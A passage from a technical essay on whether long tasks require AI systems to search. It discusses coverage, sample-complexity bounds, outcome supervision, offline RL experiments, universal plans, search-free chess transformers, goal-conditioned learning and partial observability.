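Even if all four conditions hold, the system may or may not search. A chess program can receive only the current position and return a single move, but examine millions of continuations before choosing it.

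## Does the experience needed grow with states or with sequences?

Most trained systems lack the complete map that backward induction used and have only a record of what happened when they or somebody else acted. If the experience they needed grew with the number of action sequences, a good policy would exist for a long task but no system could learn it, and the state-conditioned reply would explain very little.

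### Coverage of states and coverage of whole runs

Suppose a learner has records of an agent following a behaviour policy π₀ and wants to know how well a different policy, the target policy π, would do. The records help only if they include the situations and actions that π would lead to. Coverage measures the extent to which they include them. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) compare two versions of coverage.

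State-action coverage compares how often the two policies take a given action in a given state:

C_sa = max over h, s, a of d_h^π(s, a) / d_h^π₀(s, a),

where d_h^π(s, a) is the probability that an agent following π is in state s at step h and takes action a there. If C_sa is 20, no state-action pair is more than 20 times as common under the target policy as in the data. If the target policy takes an action that the data never contain, C_sa is infinite.

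Trajectory coverage makes the same comparison for complete runs. A trajectory τ is the full list of states and actions in one run, and

C_traj = max over τ of P^π(τ) / P^π₀(τ).

C_sa is never larger than C_traj, because the frequency of a state-action pair is the sum of the frequencies of all the trajectories that pass through it. C_sa can be exponentially smaller, because the trajectory ratio is a product of H factors, one π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) for each step. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel.

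*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with an environment whose states form a circle. Suppose the agent starts at a random point. The behaviour policy moves clockwise 60 percent of the time, and the target policy moves counterclockwise 60 percent of the time. Each counterclockwise move is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely under the target policy, so a run of 50 is 1.5^50, or about 638 million, times as likely. But both policies spend equal time in every state on average, so no state-action pair is more than 1.5 times as common under one policy as under the other.

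| Steps (H) | Largest trajectory ratio | Variance of the trajectory ratio | Largest state-action ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 50 | 638 million | about 2,200 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 4 × 10^17 | about 5 million | 1.5 |

The variance matters because a common way to estimate the target policy's reward is to weight each recorded run by its trajectory ratio. The weights average 1, but when their variance is in the millions, a few runs with enormous weights decide the estimate. Liu and colleagues weight single steps instead, multiplying the ratio of the state's visit frequencies by the ratio of the action's probabilities. On the circle these weights never exceed 1.5. (In general the learner has to estimate the ratio of visit frequencies from the data, and much of their paper is about how to do that.)

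Records that are nearly useless for a method that compares whole runs can therefore be sufficient for one that compares states. Comparing states requires less data because different runs pass through the same states. If a language model's state is all the text so far, different texts never lead to the same state, and Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage then essentially becomes trajectory coverage.

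### A lock that shows its position

State-action coverage can also be very poor. One example is a lock with 20 positions and two buttons. At each position, one button moves the lock to the next position and the other sends it back to the start. The agent can see the current position but gets no reward until the lock opens. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) uses a lock of this type with as many as 4,096 positions.

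An agent that presses buttons at random opens the 20-position lock on average once in 2^20 attempts, or about one in a million. Suppose instead that whenever a press sends the agent back to the start, it records that the other button is correct for that position, then returns there and continues. It makes at most one mistake at each of the 20 positions, so it opens the lock by its 21st attempt, after at most 230 presses. With 512 positions, it needs at most 131,840 presses, while the random agent needs more than 10^154 attempts on average.

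In terms of coverage, an agent that knows the combination always presses the right button at the last position, and the random agent gets there and does so once in a million attempts. C_sa is therefore about a million, exactly as large as C_traj, because only one route leads to the last position. Having few states doesn't help a learner whose data never reach most of them. The note-taking agent succeeds because it goes back to the edge of what it knows and tries something it hasn't tried. (If it couldn't see its position, it couldn't tell a right press from a wrong one.)

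### Bounds that hardly depend on the horizon

Theorists have proved that a more general form of this note-taking works for any task with finitely many states and actions. They usually ask how many episodes, or complete runs, an agent needs to find, with high probability, a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. For single-step tasks with S states and A actions, the minimum is on the order of SA/ε², because the agent has to try every action in every state often enough to average out chance.

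Jiang and Agarwal asked in *Open Problem* (2018) whether long tasks need more experience. Long tasks had a reputation for being very hard, but the bounds known at the time depended on the horizon only superficially. Jiang and Agarwal suspected that the technical assumptions behind the bounds had hidden the difficulty, and they conjectured that learning takes at least on the order of SAH/ε² episodes.

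*Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* refuted the conjecture with a method whose required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of H, though its computing time is exponential. In *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, Zhang, Ji and Du (2020) then gave a practical algorithm that comes close to the one-step minimum. This optimistic algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated value of each action, with larger bonuses for actions the agent has rarely tried in that state. Zhang, Ji and Du (2022) later removed the dependence on H altogether in *Horizon-Free Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

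The last column below gives each formula's value for the 10 by 10 grid, with S = 100, A = 4, H = 18 and ε = 0.1. These values leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so they show only rough sizes.

| Result | Episodes | Dependence on H | On the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for one-step tasks | SA/ε² | none | 40,000 |
| Conjectured minimum for long tasks | SAH/ε² | proportional | 720,000 |
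| *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?* | S^5 A^4/ε³ | logarithmic | 2.6 × 10^15 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2020) | SA/ε² + S²A/ε | logarithmic | 440,000 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2022) | S^9 A^3/ε² | none | 6.4 × 10^21 |

Increasing the horizon H from 100 steps to 10,000 doubles its logarithm but, with four actions available at each step, multiplies the number of possible action sequences by 4^9,900. Removing the logarithm as well is mostly of theoretical interest, because the resulting bound contains a ninth power of S. Zhang and colleagues say that the powers of S and A in that bound are not the best possible.

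These results assume that rewards are never negative and that the total in any episode is at most 1. A task that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure satisfies this at any length, so the assumption suits the long tasks in the novelty argument well. The assumption would be misleading for a task that can earn up to 1 at every step, because the total could then reach H and an error of 0.1 would be a much stricter requirement. Because the leading term grows with 1/ε², keeping the same absolute error over 100 steps would take about 10,000 times as many episodes.

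The environment must also follow the same rules at every step. If the rules change from step to step, what the agent learns at step 3 doesn't help at step 4, so it effectively faces S × H states and the number of episodes has to grow in proportion to H. Even under the original assumptions, a longer episode contains more actions, so total experience still grows at least linearly with the horizon.

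Linear growth is much slower than exponential growth, so these bounds are the best support for the reply as a claim about learning. But they replace A^H with S, which can also be very large. For a situation described by 30 yes-or-no facts, with four actions and ε = 0.1, the one-step minimum is already about 430 billion episodes. That figure applies to an agent that learns about each state separately, and a system that generalises between similar states could need fewer episodes.

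### Looking ahead instead of learning every state

*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2001) instead removes the number of states from the running time. Its algorithm needs a simulator that takes any state and action and returns a random next state and reward. The algorithm tries each action several times from the current state, then does the same from each resulting state, down to a fixed depth. It applies backward induction to this tree and returns the best first action. After the agent acts, the algorithm starts again from the new state.

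With four actions and ten samples of each, a tree of depth 5 ends in 40^5, or about 100 million, sampled states. If every action could lead to a million different states, the full tree would end in about 10^33. Kearns and colleagues prove that a sampled tree covering a vanishing fraction of the full one is enough to choose a near-optimal action, however many states there are. But the sampled tree grows exponentially with depth. Each further level multiplies the number of end points by 40, so at depth 10 there are about 10^16.

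*Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, a list of results in the field, gives the number of samples sparse sampling needs as A^O(T), where T is the horizon. It also covers Q-learning, a method that learns a value for every state-action pair and needs on the order of SA samples from the same kind of simulator. The two can be compared roughly by using A^T for sparse sampling, although this underestimates the samples it needs. With four actions and the 100 cells of the grid, sparse sampling needs fewer samples than Q-learning only for tasks of up to four steps, and the goal is 18 steps away. With the billion states of the 30 facts, it needs fewer for tasks of up to 15 steps.

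The search tree grows exponentially with the length of the task, which is a problem for the novelty argument because long tasks were supposed to make search necessary. A defender can fairly say that looking ahead becomes attractive when there are too many states to learn one by one. But a system that searches over a long horizon still needs some way to stop early or ignore most of the tree, such as a learned estimate of how good a state is.

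### When feedback comes only at the end

The agent at the lock found out after every press whether it had gone wrong. Grading every step like this is called process supervision. On many long tasks, a learner instead gets a single grade for the whole run, which is called outcome supervision. Jia and colleagues prove that learning from outcome supervision is no harder than learning from process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the horizon. This contradicts what they describe as the conventional view, that outcome supervision is fundamentally harder because it requires trajectory coverage, meaning data that covers whole runs.

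Suppose, for example, that every run goes through the same doorway halfway, by corridor A or B before it and corridor C or D after it, and that the grade is the sum of the scores for the two halves. In the records, A then C scored 0.5, A then D scored 0.7, and B then C scored 0.6. Replacing C with D adds 0.2, so B then D must score 0.8, although no recorded run took that route. The records don't determine whether A contributes 0.1 and C 0.4, or A 0.3 and C 0.2, but every split that fits them gives the same 0.8 for B then D.

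For larger problems, Jia and colleagues fit a reward for each state-action pair so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. Let f(s, a) be the remaining error for one pair, and f(τ) the sum of these errors along a trajectory. The danger is that a large positive error early in a run cancels a large negative one later on, so the totals look right in the data and turn out wrong under another policy. Their change-of-trajectory-measure lemma limits the damage:

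E_π[f(τ)²] ≲ H³ · C_sa · E_π₀[f(τ)²],

where ≲ leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. If the fitted rewards predict the totals well on the recorded runs, they also do so on the target policy's runs, with an average squared error at most about H³ · C_sa times as large.

The proof relies on the Markov property. Given a state that many recorded runs visit, what came before it and what comes after it are independent, so the errors in the two parts can't consistently cancel. If the error in either part varied a lot, the total error would too, which the good fit rules out. The error accumulated by the time the agent reaches a well-visited state is therefore nearly the same whichever way it came, as it was at the doorway. States where this fails must be rare in the data, and the target policy visits them at most C_sa times as often as they appear there. The proof applies this factor to individual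 states and never multiplies it over the steps of a run.

On the circle with 50 steps, the lemma's factor, H³ · C_sa, is 187,500, and the trajectory ratio is 638 million. At ten steps the lemma's factor is larger, at 1,500 compared with 58, but from 25 steps on it is smaller. H³ is still large (a million at 100 steps), and Jia and colleagues leave open whether it can be reduced. The grade also has to be a sum of contributions from individual states and actions. If D were worth more after B than after A, the doorway would no longer be a complete state, and the prediction of 0.8 would be wrong.

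*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reaches a less favourable result for outcome supervision under different assumptions. Its learner has to check chains of reasoning that differ in one faulty step but cannot be told apart by their final answers. Process supervision needs about 6.7 times fewer examples than outcome supervision for 20 steps, and about 21.7 times fewer for 100. Both figures equal the number of steps divided by its natural logarithm, so the gap grows a little more slowly than the length of the task. This is a real disadvantage for outcome supervision, but it is within the polynomial factors that Jia and colleagues allow.

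### Why long tasks still defeat learners in practice

The bounds describe what can be learned from the data, but a particular training method may do much worse. Park and colleagues tested this with offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns only from a fixed set of records. They used four simulated robot tasks: moving eight cubes to given places, solving the puzzle Lights Out with 20 buttons and with 24, and steering a humanoid through a giant maze. For each task, they generated up to a billion transitions (single steps with their results), a thousand times the usual amount.

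The experiments were meant to remove every other difficulty. The learner received the exact state instead of camera images, and every test goal was similar to the data. The methods generally did well on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons. None of the four standard methods solved all four full tasks, and all of them failed completely on the one with eight cubes. A network 35 times larger did better on some tasks but didn't master them.

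More data often made little difference. On the 20-button puzzle, SAC+BC, a standard method that learns values while staying close to the recorded behaviour, succeeded in 15 percent of trials with a million transitions and 19 percent with a billion. With a billion, it nearly always reached one of the five test goals and never reached the other four. SHARSA, which Park and colleagues designed to shorten the horizon, went from 0 to 93 percent on the same data sets.

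These are the success rates in percent with a billion transitions, after one million of the five million training steps:

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | 24 buttons | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC+BC | 0 | 19 | 11 | 5 |
| SAC+BC with multi-step value updates | 0 | 20 | 7 | 82 |
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation with subgoals | 20 | 4 | 2 | 19 |
| SHARSA | 20 | 93 | 56 | 48 |

Park and colleagues find two ways in which a long horizon hurts learning, even though each of these policies takes only the current state and the goal as input. One is that errors accumulate in the value estimates, because many methods estimate each state's value from their own estimate for the next state. If each update added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the estimate at the start of a 4,096-step task would be off by about 41. Updating over 64 steps at a time would reduce the number of updates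 to 64 and the error to 0.64.

They isolated this effect with the visible lock. The data covered every button at every position equally often, so exploration did not affect the results. As the lock grew, a learner that updated one step at a time still got worse faster than one that updated 64 steps at a time, and its errors increased with the distance from the end. The lock is an especially hard case because a wrong press at the first position adds only one step to a run of thousands, so the learner has to distinguish two almost equal values where its estimates are worst.

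The policy is also hard to fit when the goal is far away, even if the values are perfect, because the right action can depend on the layout of the whole environment. Subgoals help because the policy that chooses actions then only has to reach a point 25 or 50 steps away. Adding subgoals, with no other change, raised the success rate of imitation from 0 to 20 percent with the eight cubes.

All of this is consistent with the horizon-free bounds, which apply to algorithms that keep separate statistics for every state-action pair. A neural network's errors, by contrast, don't necessarily shrink as the data grow. Park and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues as a reason to think that the horizon is not a fundamental barrier, and ask whether deep reinforcement learning can use the same principle.

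The puzzles are better evidence than the cubes that the horizon causes the failures. Twenty buttons that are each on or off have about a million combinations, which a billion transitions can cover, and SHARSA's 93 percent success rate shows that the data were good enough. Eight cubes with only 20 possible places each would have nearly 26 billion arrangements. Success with two cubes is therefore weak evidence that the data covered eight, and some of the failure with eight may be due to the number of states.

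SHARSA's success on the puzzles also gives the novelty argument some support. At run time it generates 32 candidate subgoals, rates them with a learned value function, and picks the best. This is a small search, but its designers built it in, so the network didn't have to discover it. Imitation with subgoals but without this comparison reached only 4 percent success on the 20-button puzzle. In the maze, however, the best result in the table came from SAC+BC with multi-step updates, whose policy outputs an action without comparing candidates. Long tasks made learning harder in all these experiments, but what helped most depended on the task.

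Shortening the horizon also has limits. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even in simple deterministic tasks with unlimited data. Suppose an action brings a small penalty now and a large reward 60 steps later. A learner that scores 50-step segments only by the rewards inside them will count the penalty against the action but never credit it with the later reward. The multi-step methods of Park and colleagues add an estimate of the rewards after the segment, so they can still account for the later reward, provided that the recorded behaviour within each segment was close to optimal.

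## When almost every state is new

The learning bounds depend on the number of states. Every extra yes-or-no feature doubles that number, just as every extra step doubles the number of sequences in a task with two actions. A hundred features give more than 10^30 states, and no learner will visit more than a tiny fraction of them. A defender of the novelty argument can therefore object that conditioning on the state doesn't help, because on a realistic task almost every state is new too.

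### Counting universal plans

In *Universal Planning* (*AI Magazine*, winter 1989), Ginsberg made this objection to Schoppers's universal plans and several similar systems. He counted any function from situations to actions as a universal plan, as long as the agent could carry out each action immediately, so an entry couldn't tell the agent to stop and think. Ginsberg accepted that universal plans exist as mathematical functions, but doubted that anyone could store one.

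Suppose a robot has n sensors that each read 0 or 1, and a actuators that are each on or off. There are 2^n combinations of readings and 2^a combinations of actions, which makes (2^a)^(2^n) different universal plans. Now suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g gates with two inputs each. A gate can be one of 16 types, and each of the 2g gate inputs and a actuators can connect to any of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

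16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a)

circuits of size g. Each circuit computes only one plan, so there must be at least as many circuits as plans. Solving for g gives a number of gates that Ginsberg puts on the order of 2^n.

With a single actuator, this count gives about 60 gates for 10 sensors, 20 million for 30 sensors, and 15 billion for 40. Using a single actuator is a drastic simplification, because the circuit only decides whether to act. The result applies to a typical plan, one picked at random from all possible functions. It also assumes that every combination of readings can occur and that the readings are enough to determine the right action.

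Ginsberg gave several examples of tasks he expected to need large plans. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 situations. The computer scientist Nils Nilsson had produced a universal plan for this task, but he had added sensors that reported how much of the word was finished and which block to move first. Ginsberg was hardly surprised that a plan could succeed with such sensors. He also pointed out that moving one chess piece by one square can change the best move completely, so he saw no reason to expect a compact plan for chess.

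He also used Schoppers's own example of a baby who keeps knocking the blocks over. After the second or third time, Ginsberg said, he might carry both blocks to the target at once or lock the baby in the bathroom. His choice could depend on whose baby it was, so the relevant facts include much more than the positions of the blocks.

Ginsberg conceded that an agent could prepare for all the reasonably likely contingencies, and that an approximate universal plan might be good enough for walking or playing a video game. He objected to preparing for every situation, and to relying on an approximate plan for tasks where we would expect an agent to do better by thinking longer.

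He also saw that the count seems to rule out his own alternative, because a computer running a planning program is a collection of gates too. He replied that people do figure out what to do, and that a machine might do the same because the world behaves in predictable ways.

### A small circuit for 10^56 arrangements

*Penguins Can Make Cake* (Chapman 1989), a reply in the same issue, argued that the count applies to arbitrary functions and that real tasks are not arbitrary. The same counting argument would imply that vision needs a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and that a company's data processing takes work that grows exponentially with the number of records. Both are feasible because their inputs are highly structured.

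Chapman wrote a program called Blockhead to demonstrate this on a harder version of the fruitcake problem. Blockhead copies whatever stack of blocks it finds furthest to the right. His demonstration uses 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10^56) ways, and Chapman reports that the program acts correctly in all of them. The circuit that makes the decisions has 152 gates.

The circuit is so small because it never receives a full description of the scene. It works with a visual system that keeps a handful of markers, each pointing to one place in the image. The circuit can make the visual system move a marker or find a block with a certain letter. The visual system sends back whether a marked place contains a block, the table or empty space, which letter is on the block, and whether two markers are in the same place.

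To copy a stack, Blockhead goes through these steps:

1. It puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the bottom of that stack, and jumps it to the right until there are no more stacks.
2. It reads the letter on the marked block and puts a second marker on another block with the same letter.
3. It moves a third marker to the top of the pile above that second block, and puts blocks from the pile on the table until the one it wants is clear.
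4. It adds this block to the copy, moves the first marker up by one block, and repeats the process until the first marker points at empty space.

While Blockhead clears a pile, it makes no difference which blocks are in the pile or how the rest of the table looks. In Chapman's words, "Avoiding representing irrelevant distinctions collapses the state space."

The markers are also a form of memory, so Blockhead can respond differently to the same image at different times. Chapman gives this as a second reason the count doesn't apply, since Ginsberg's universal plans have no memory. In principle, the arrangement of the blocks is enough to determine a good next move, so a policy without memory also exists, but the markers make the rule much shorter.

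One could object that Blockhead's visual system gives away the answer, as Nilsson's sensors did. Chapman replies that all its operations except reading letters would work in any scene, and that colours could replace the letters. He admits that the program takes the blocks' positions from the simulation's data instead of recognising them in an image. A more serious limitation is that Chapman designed the rule himself, in a day, so while Blockhead is good evidence that a short rule can handle an enormous number of states, it doesn't show that a learner would find that rule.

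Not every task has such a rule. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* proves that, if a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, some very restricted planning problems have no universal plan that is compact, quick to compute and sure to reach the goal whenever it is reachable.

### Coverage over the distinctions that matter

State abstraction means treating different states as the same because their differences don't matter. Suppose the 10 by 10 grid also contains 30 lamps that can each be on or off, which raises the number of states from 100 to about 107 billion. A thousand recorded runs of 18 moves contain at most 19,000 of these states, so practically every state in a later run will be new. But if the lamps don't affect movement, the same 99 arrows are still enough, and the thousand runs may well have passed through every cell.

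The number of distinctions an agent needs to make depends on what it has to work out. An agent that follows the rule "Go east until the last column, then go north" only needs to know whether it is in the last column to choose a move, but it needs to know more to predict how many moves remain. A method that learns the value of each state therefore needs finer distinctions than one that only learns which action to take.

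The right route could also depend on all 30 lamps. Suppose a wall blocks the eastern route when the number of lit lamps is even, and the northern route when it is odd. Switching any one lamp then changes the right route. The rule is still short, because a circuit of 29 gates can compute whether the number is even. But a learner that treats a new pattern like the most similar one in its data could do very badly, because two patterns that differ in one lamp always require different routes.

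The number of raw states is therefore a poor guide to whether a learner will cope with new ones. It must learn which differences between states matter and the rule that connects them to actions, and we can find out whether it has by testing it on states that were not in its data.

### Chess without explicit search

Chess is a good test because players leave familiar positions within a few moves. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to play it without looking ahead at possible continuations. They took about 530 million different positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine that does search, then spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move in every position, estimating the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single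 machine about 8,864 days.

The largest network has 270 million parameters and is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Given a position and a move, it predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, the program uses the network to rate every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest rating.

In a test set of ordinary games, 14.7 percent of the positions had also appeared in training, mostly from the opening. In a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33 percent had. The largest network solved 95.4 percent of the puzzles, where a solution counted only if every move was right. Against people on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 in blitz, or fast chess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level.

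This is strong evidence that handling new states doesn't require explicit search. In Ginsberg's terms, the network is an approximate universal plan, and it plays chess very well, even though he had used chess as an example of a task without a compact plan. He was right that the plan would not be exact. Against other programs, the network's rating was only 2299, compared with 2713 for the version of Stockfish that labelled its data. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that its occasional tactical mistakes may hurt its results more against programs than against people, but also that Lichess ratings for the two groups of opponents may not be comparable.

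Ruoss and colleagues removed duplicate positions from their training data, so a common opening position counted no more than a rare one. When they instead trained a smaller network on positions at their natural frequency, its puzzle accuracy fell from 83.3 to 49.9 percent. They suspect that the deduplicated set worked better because it was more diverse.

A network that plays "without explicit search" can still compare its ratings of the 30 or so available moves before one is chosen. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to name Stockfish's preferred move directly, without comparing ratings. These were weaker, partly because they had only one label per position instead of about 30. With equal numbers of labels, a network that rated moves was still about 250 Elo points stronger, enough to score roughly four fifths of the available points in games between the two. This is possibly because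 the networks that named a move were trained only on the best moves and never learned how bad the others were.

Searching during play also makes a program stronger. Leela Chess Zero, another chess program, has a network that can play alone or guide a search. In a tournament between programs, its rating was 2418 when it only compared the values of the positions after each move, and 2858 when it searched with 400 simulated lines of play. This supports Ginsberg's point about thinking for longer, because the program chose better moves with more computation.

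Ruoss and colleagues report two problems that arise because their network receives only the current position as input. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network can't tell how often a position has occurred. They added a check that treats a move as a draw if it would trigger this rule, but the network still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

The network also sometimes fails to finish games it has almost won. The training data gave every forced checkmate a winning chance of 100 percent, whether it took three moves or ten. In an overwhelming position, several moves can therefore get the top rating, and the program may switch between ways of winning without completing any. An agent on the grid could wander in the same way if its table recorded only that the goal was reachable and not how far away it was.

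To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose among the network's top five moves when both the network and Stockfish rated all five above 99 percent. The program therefore had some help from search in its Lichess games, but only in positions that were already practically won.

### Positions that ordinary chess never produces

A position can be new and still resemble many others in the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, used stranger positions. They trained a network of the same size to name the best move, after removing all positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The network therefore never saw a player with three queens or with two bishops on squares of the same colour. They then tested it on such positions and on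 others that were even less like its training data:

| Test positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100 | 56.3 |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100 | 70.5 |
| Puzzles with the removed features | 99.6 | 67.7 |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6 | 30.6 |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 |
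| Up to 15 knights and 4 rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network had evidently learned how the pieces move in a form that carries over to very unfamiliar boards. Its judgement about which move is best carried over less well. (Choosing a different move from Stockfish isn't always a mistake, especially at the start of a game, where many moves are good. Puzzles usually have only one good move.)

Results in full games were similar. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against five deliberately weakened versions of Stockfish. It came third of six in standard chess but fifth in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. Against opponents on Lichess, however, its ratings in the two games were almost the same, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling the pieces also makes people play worse, because they rely on familiar patterns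 and memorised openings, while Stockfish searches for good moves the same way in both games.

A more modest version of the novelty argument is that a system without explicit search can handle many new states, but a system that searches may lose less of its strength as the states become more unusual.

The network did worst at Horde, in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. It won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, and finished last. The rules for moving most of the pieces were familiar, but Black's goal was not, and the network's input described only the board.

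### Familiar states and unfamiliar goals

An agent that pursues different goals needs the goal as a second input. Its policy becomes π(a | s, g), the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. With S states, any of which can be the goal, there are about S² state-goal pairs. The 10 by 10 grid has 100 × 99 = 9,900 pairs of a starting cell and a different goal, and the 20 by 20 grid has 159,600. When 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state, there are about 10^18 pairs.

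In Hubinger and colleagues' model, varying the goal can also increase N, the number of instances that need their own policy. The novelty argument is therefore stronger for agents with many goals than for agents with only one.

One recorded run can teach an agent about many pairs of state and goal, because every later state in the run can serve as a goal for the earlier ones. A run of 18 moves through 19 different cells gives 19 × 18/2 = 171 pairs. For each pair, the agent learns to imitate the action recorded in the earlier state, given the later state as the goal.

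*Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) examines what this method leaves out. Suppose half the recorded runs go from a library through a square to a station, and the other half from a park through the same square to a museum. The data contain every step needed to get from the library to the museum, but no run contains both places, and collecting more runs of the same two kinds would not produce one that does.

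Combining parts of different runs to solve such a task is called stitching. Backward induction does this automatically, because it first finds that the museum is reachable from the square and then that the square is reachable from the library. Imitation is not guaranteed to do this, even though the starting state and the goal are both familiar.

Ghugare and colleagues tested this in mazes of three sizes, with a rolling ball and a simulated four-legged robot. They collected the data with several policies, each staying in its own region of the maze, and the regions overlapped only slightly. At test time, the start was in one region and the goal in another. Two well-known imitation methods, Decision Transformer and RvS, performed poorly. In the ball mazes, giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data helped very little, and adding layers to its network made no difference.

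Earlier studies had reported good results for such methods in similar mazes. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start-goal pairs in those tests were already in the training data, so success hadn't required stitching.

Ghugare and colleagues also found that a network can succeed on a new pair by accident. In a miniature task with five states, 3 of 10 trained networks reached a goal that they had never seen paired with the starting state. Those three had learned to take the same action from that state whatever the goal, and that action happened to be right. The other seven had learned to ignore the state, and failed. When the researchers changed the data so that the right action depended on the goal, all ten failed.

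They remedy this by creating the missing pairs during training. They group states that are close together, so that they can give a run to one state a later goal from another run that passes through the same group. In the town example, the museum can serve as the goal for a run from the library to the square. The change improved RvS on five of the six maze tasks. It depends on a good measure of closeness, since two points on opposite sides of a wall may be close in space but far apart by any available route.

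In either case, the agent doesn't have to search for the combined route at run time, because backward induction and the borrowed goals both connect the pieces during training. The resulting policy can then choose one action at a time, so solving a new start-goal pair is weak evidence of internal search.

### From nearby goals to distant ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) examines when an agent that has learned to reach nearby goals can also reach distant ones. On the 10 by 10 grid, only 1,004 of the 9,900 pairs of start and goal are at most two moves apart, so an agent that could generalize from those would need to learn only about a tenth of the pairs.

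Their method uses a distance d(s, g) from each state to each goal. The distance may differ in the two directions, as it does on a one-way street, but it has to obey the triangle inequality:

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

In other words, going through a waypoint w can't be shorter than the shortest route. A policy that always takes the action with the smallest remaining distance can then treat a distant goal in the same way as a waypoint on the shortest route to it:

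π(a | s, g) = π(a | s, w).

Myers and colleagues call this planning invariance, because the agent gains nothing from having a planner break the route into stages.

The proof works by doubling. Suppose the policy is optimal for all goals up to two moves away. A goal four moves away has a waypoint halfway along the shortest route, and the policy already takes the best first action towards that waypoint. Planning invariance means it takes the same action towards the goal, so it is optimal for goals up to four moves away. Repeating the argument extends this to eight moves, then sixteen, and one more doubling covers the whole grid.

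The proof requires the policy to be optimal for nearby goals everywhere, and Myers and colleagues make no claim about states the agent has never seen. A policy that acts at random is perfectly planning-invariant because it ignores both the goal and any waypoint, but it can't reliably reach even nearby goals.

Real systems also lose some accuracy with each doubling. Myers and colleagues write η for the share of successes that remains when the distance doubles. If an agent always reaches goals 10 metres away and η is 0.8, it reaches 80 percent of goals at 20 metres, 64 percent at 40 metres and 51 percent at 80 metres. If η is 0.5, it reaches 12.5 percent at 80 metres. Myers and colleagues define an agent's reach as the sum of its success rates over all distances, and show that this sum is infinite whenever η is at least 0.5. An agent's reach can therefore be infinite even if its success rate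 falls towards zero.

In a simple navigation task, Myers and colleagues estimated distances from short runs, then repeatedly lowered any estimate that was longer than a route through a third state. The resulting policy reached distant goals almost perfectly. This correction is close to Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes, so it amounts to planning before the agent is used. Among the neural networks they tried on a similar task, the one designed around the triangle inequality had an η of about 0.8, and several others were near 0.5.

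They also trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals no more than 10 metres away and tested it on goals farther away. Several methods generalised to some extent, but none perfectly. The method based on the triangle inequality kept more of its successes than a standard method did in a winding maze and with a simulated humanoid.

Planning invariance also helps explain why Park and colleagues' imitation policy did better with subgoals, which would have made no difference to a planning-invariant policy. Their policy had apparently learned something about nearby goals that it couldn't apply to distant ones.

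Learning only nearby goals reduces the number of goals to learn for each state, but the number of states stays the same. With 30 yes-or-no facts, each state has 30 neighbours that differ from it in one fact, which makes about 32 billion nearby pairs. That is far fewer than 10^18, but still too many to learn separately, so the agent would also have to recognise which of the 30 facts matter for its goal.

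## When the agent cannot see the whole state

A rule that needs only the current state doesn't help an agent that can't tell which state it is in. The edge sensor on the 10 by 10 grid gives the same reading in all 64 interior cells. This doesn't matter when the goal is in the north-east corner, because east is a good move from every interior cell. An agent that goes east until the sensor detects the eastern edge, and then goes north, takes a shortest path.

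Now suppose the goal is the fifth cell of the fifth row. Different interior cells need different moves, but a rule that uses only the sensor has to treat them all alike. An agent that starts in the south-west corner and always responds to the same reading with the same move never reaches this goal. It can be reached by an agent that counts its moves, going four cells east and four cells north.

Aliasing occurs when several states produce the same observation, and it is a problem when those states need different actions. The usual model is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its states have the Markov property, but the agent receives only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state. The theorem that the history adds nothing once the current state is known does not hold in general when the agent knows only the current observation.

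### One bit at the end of a corridor

The T-maze, a test that AI researchers borrowed from neuroscience, reduces the problem to a single decision. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) describes a version called the Passive T-Maze. The agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a cue shows which of two goals is correct. It walks to the junction at the far end and turns towards one of the goals. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the correct goal and a small penalty for every step on which it is behind schedule.

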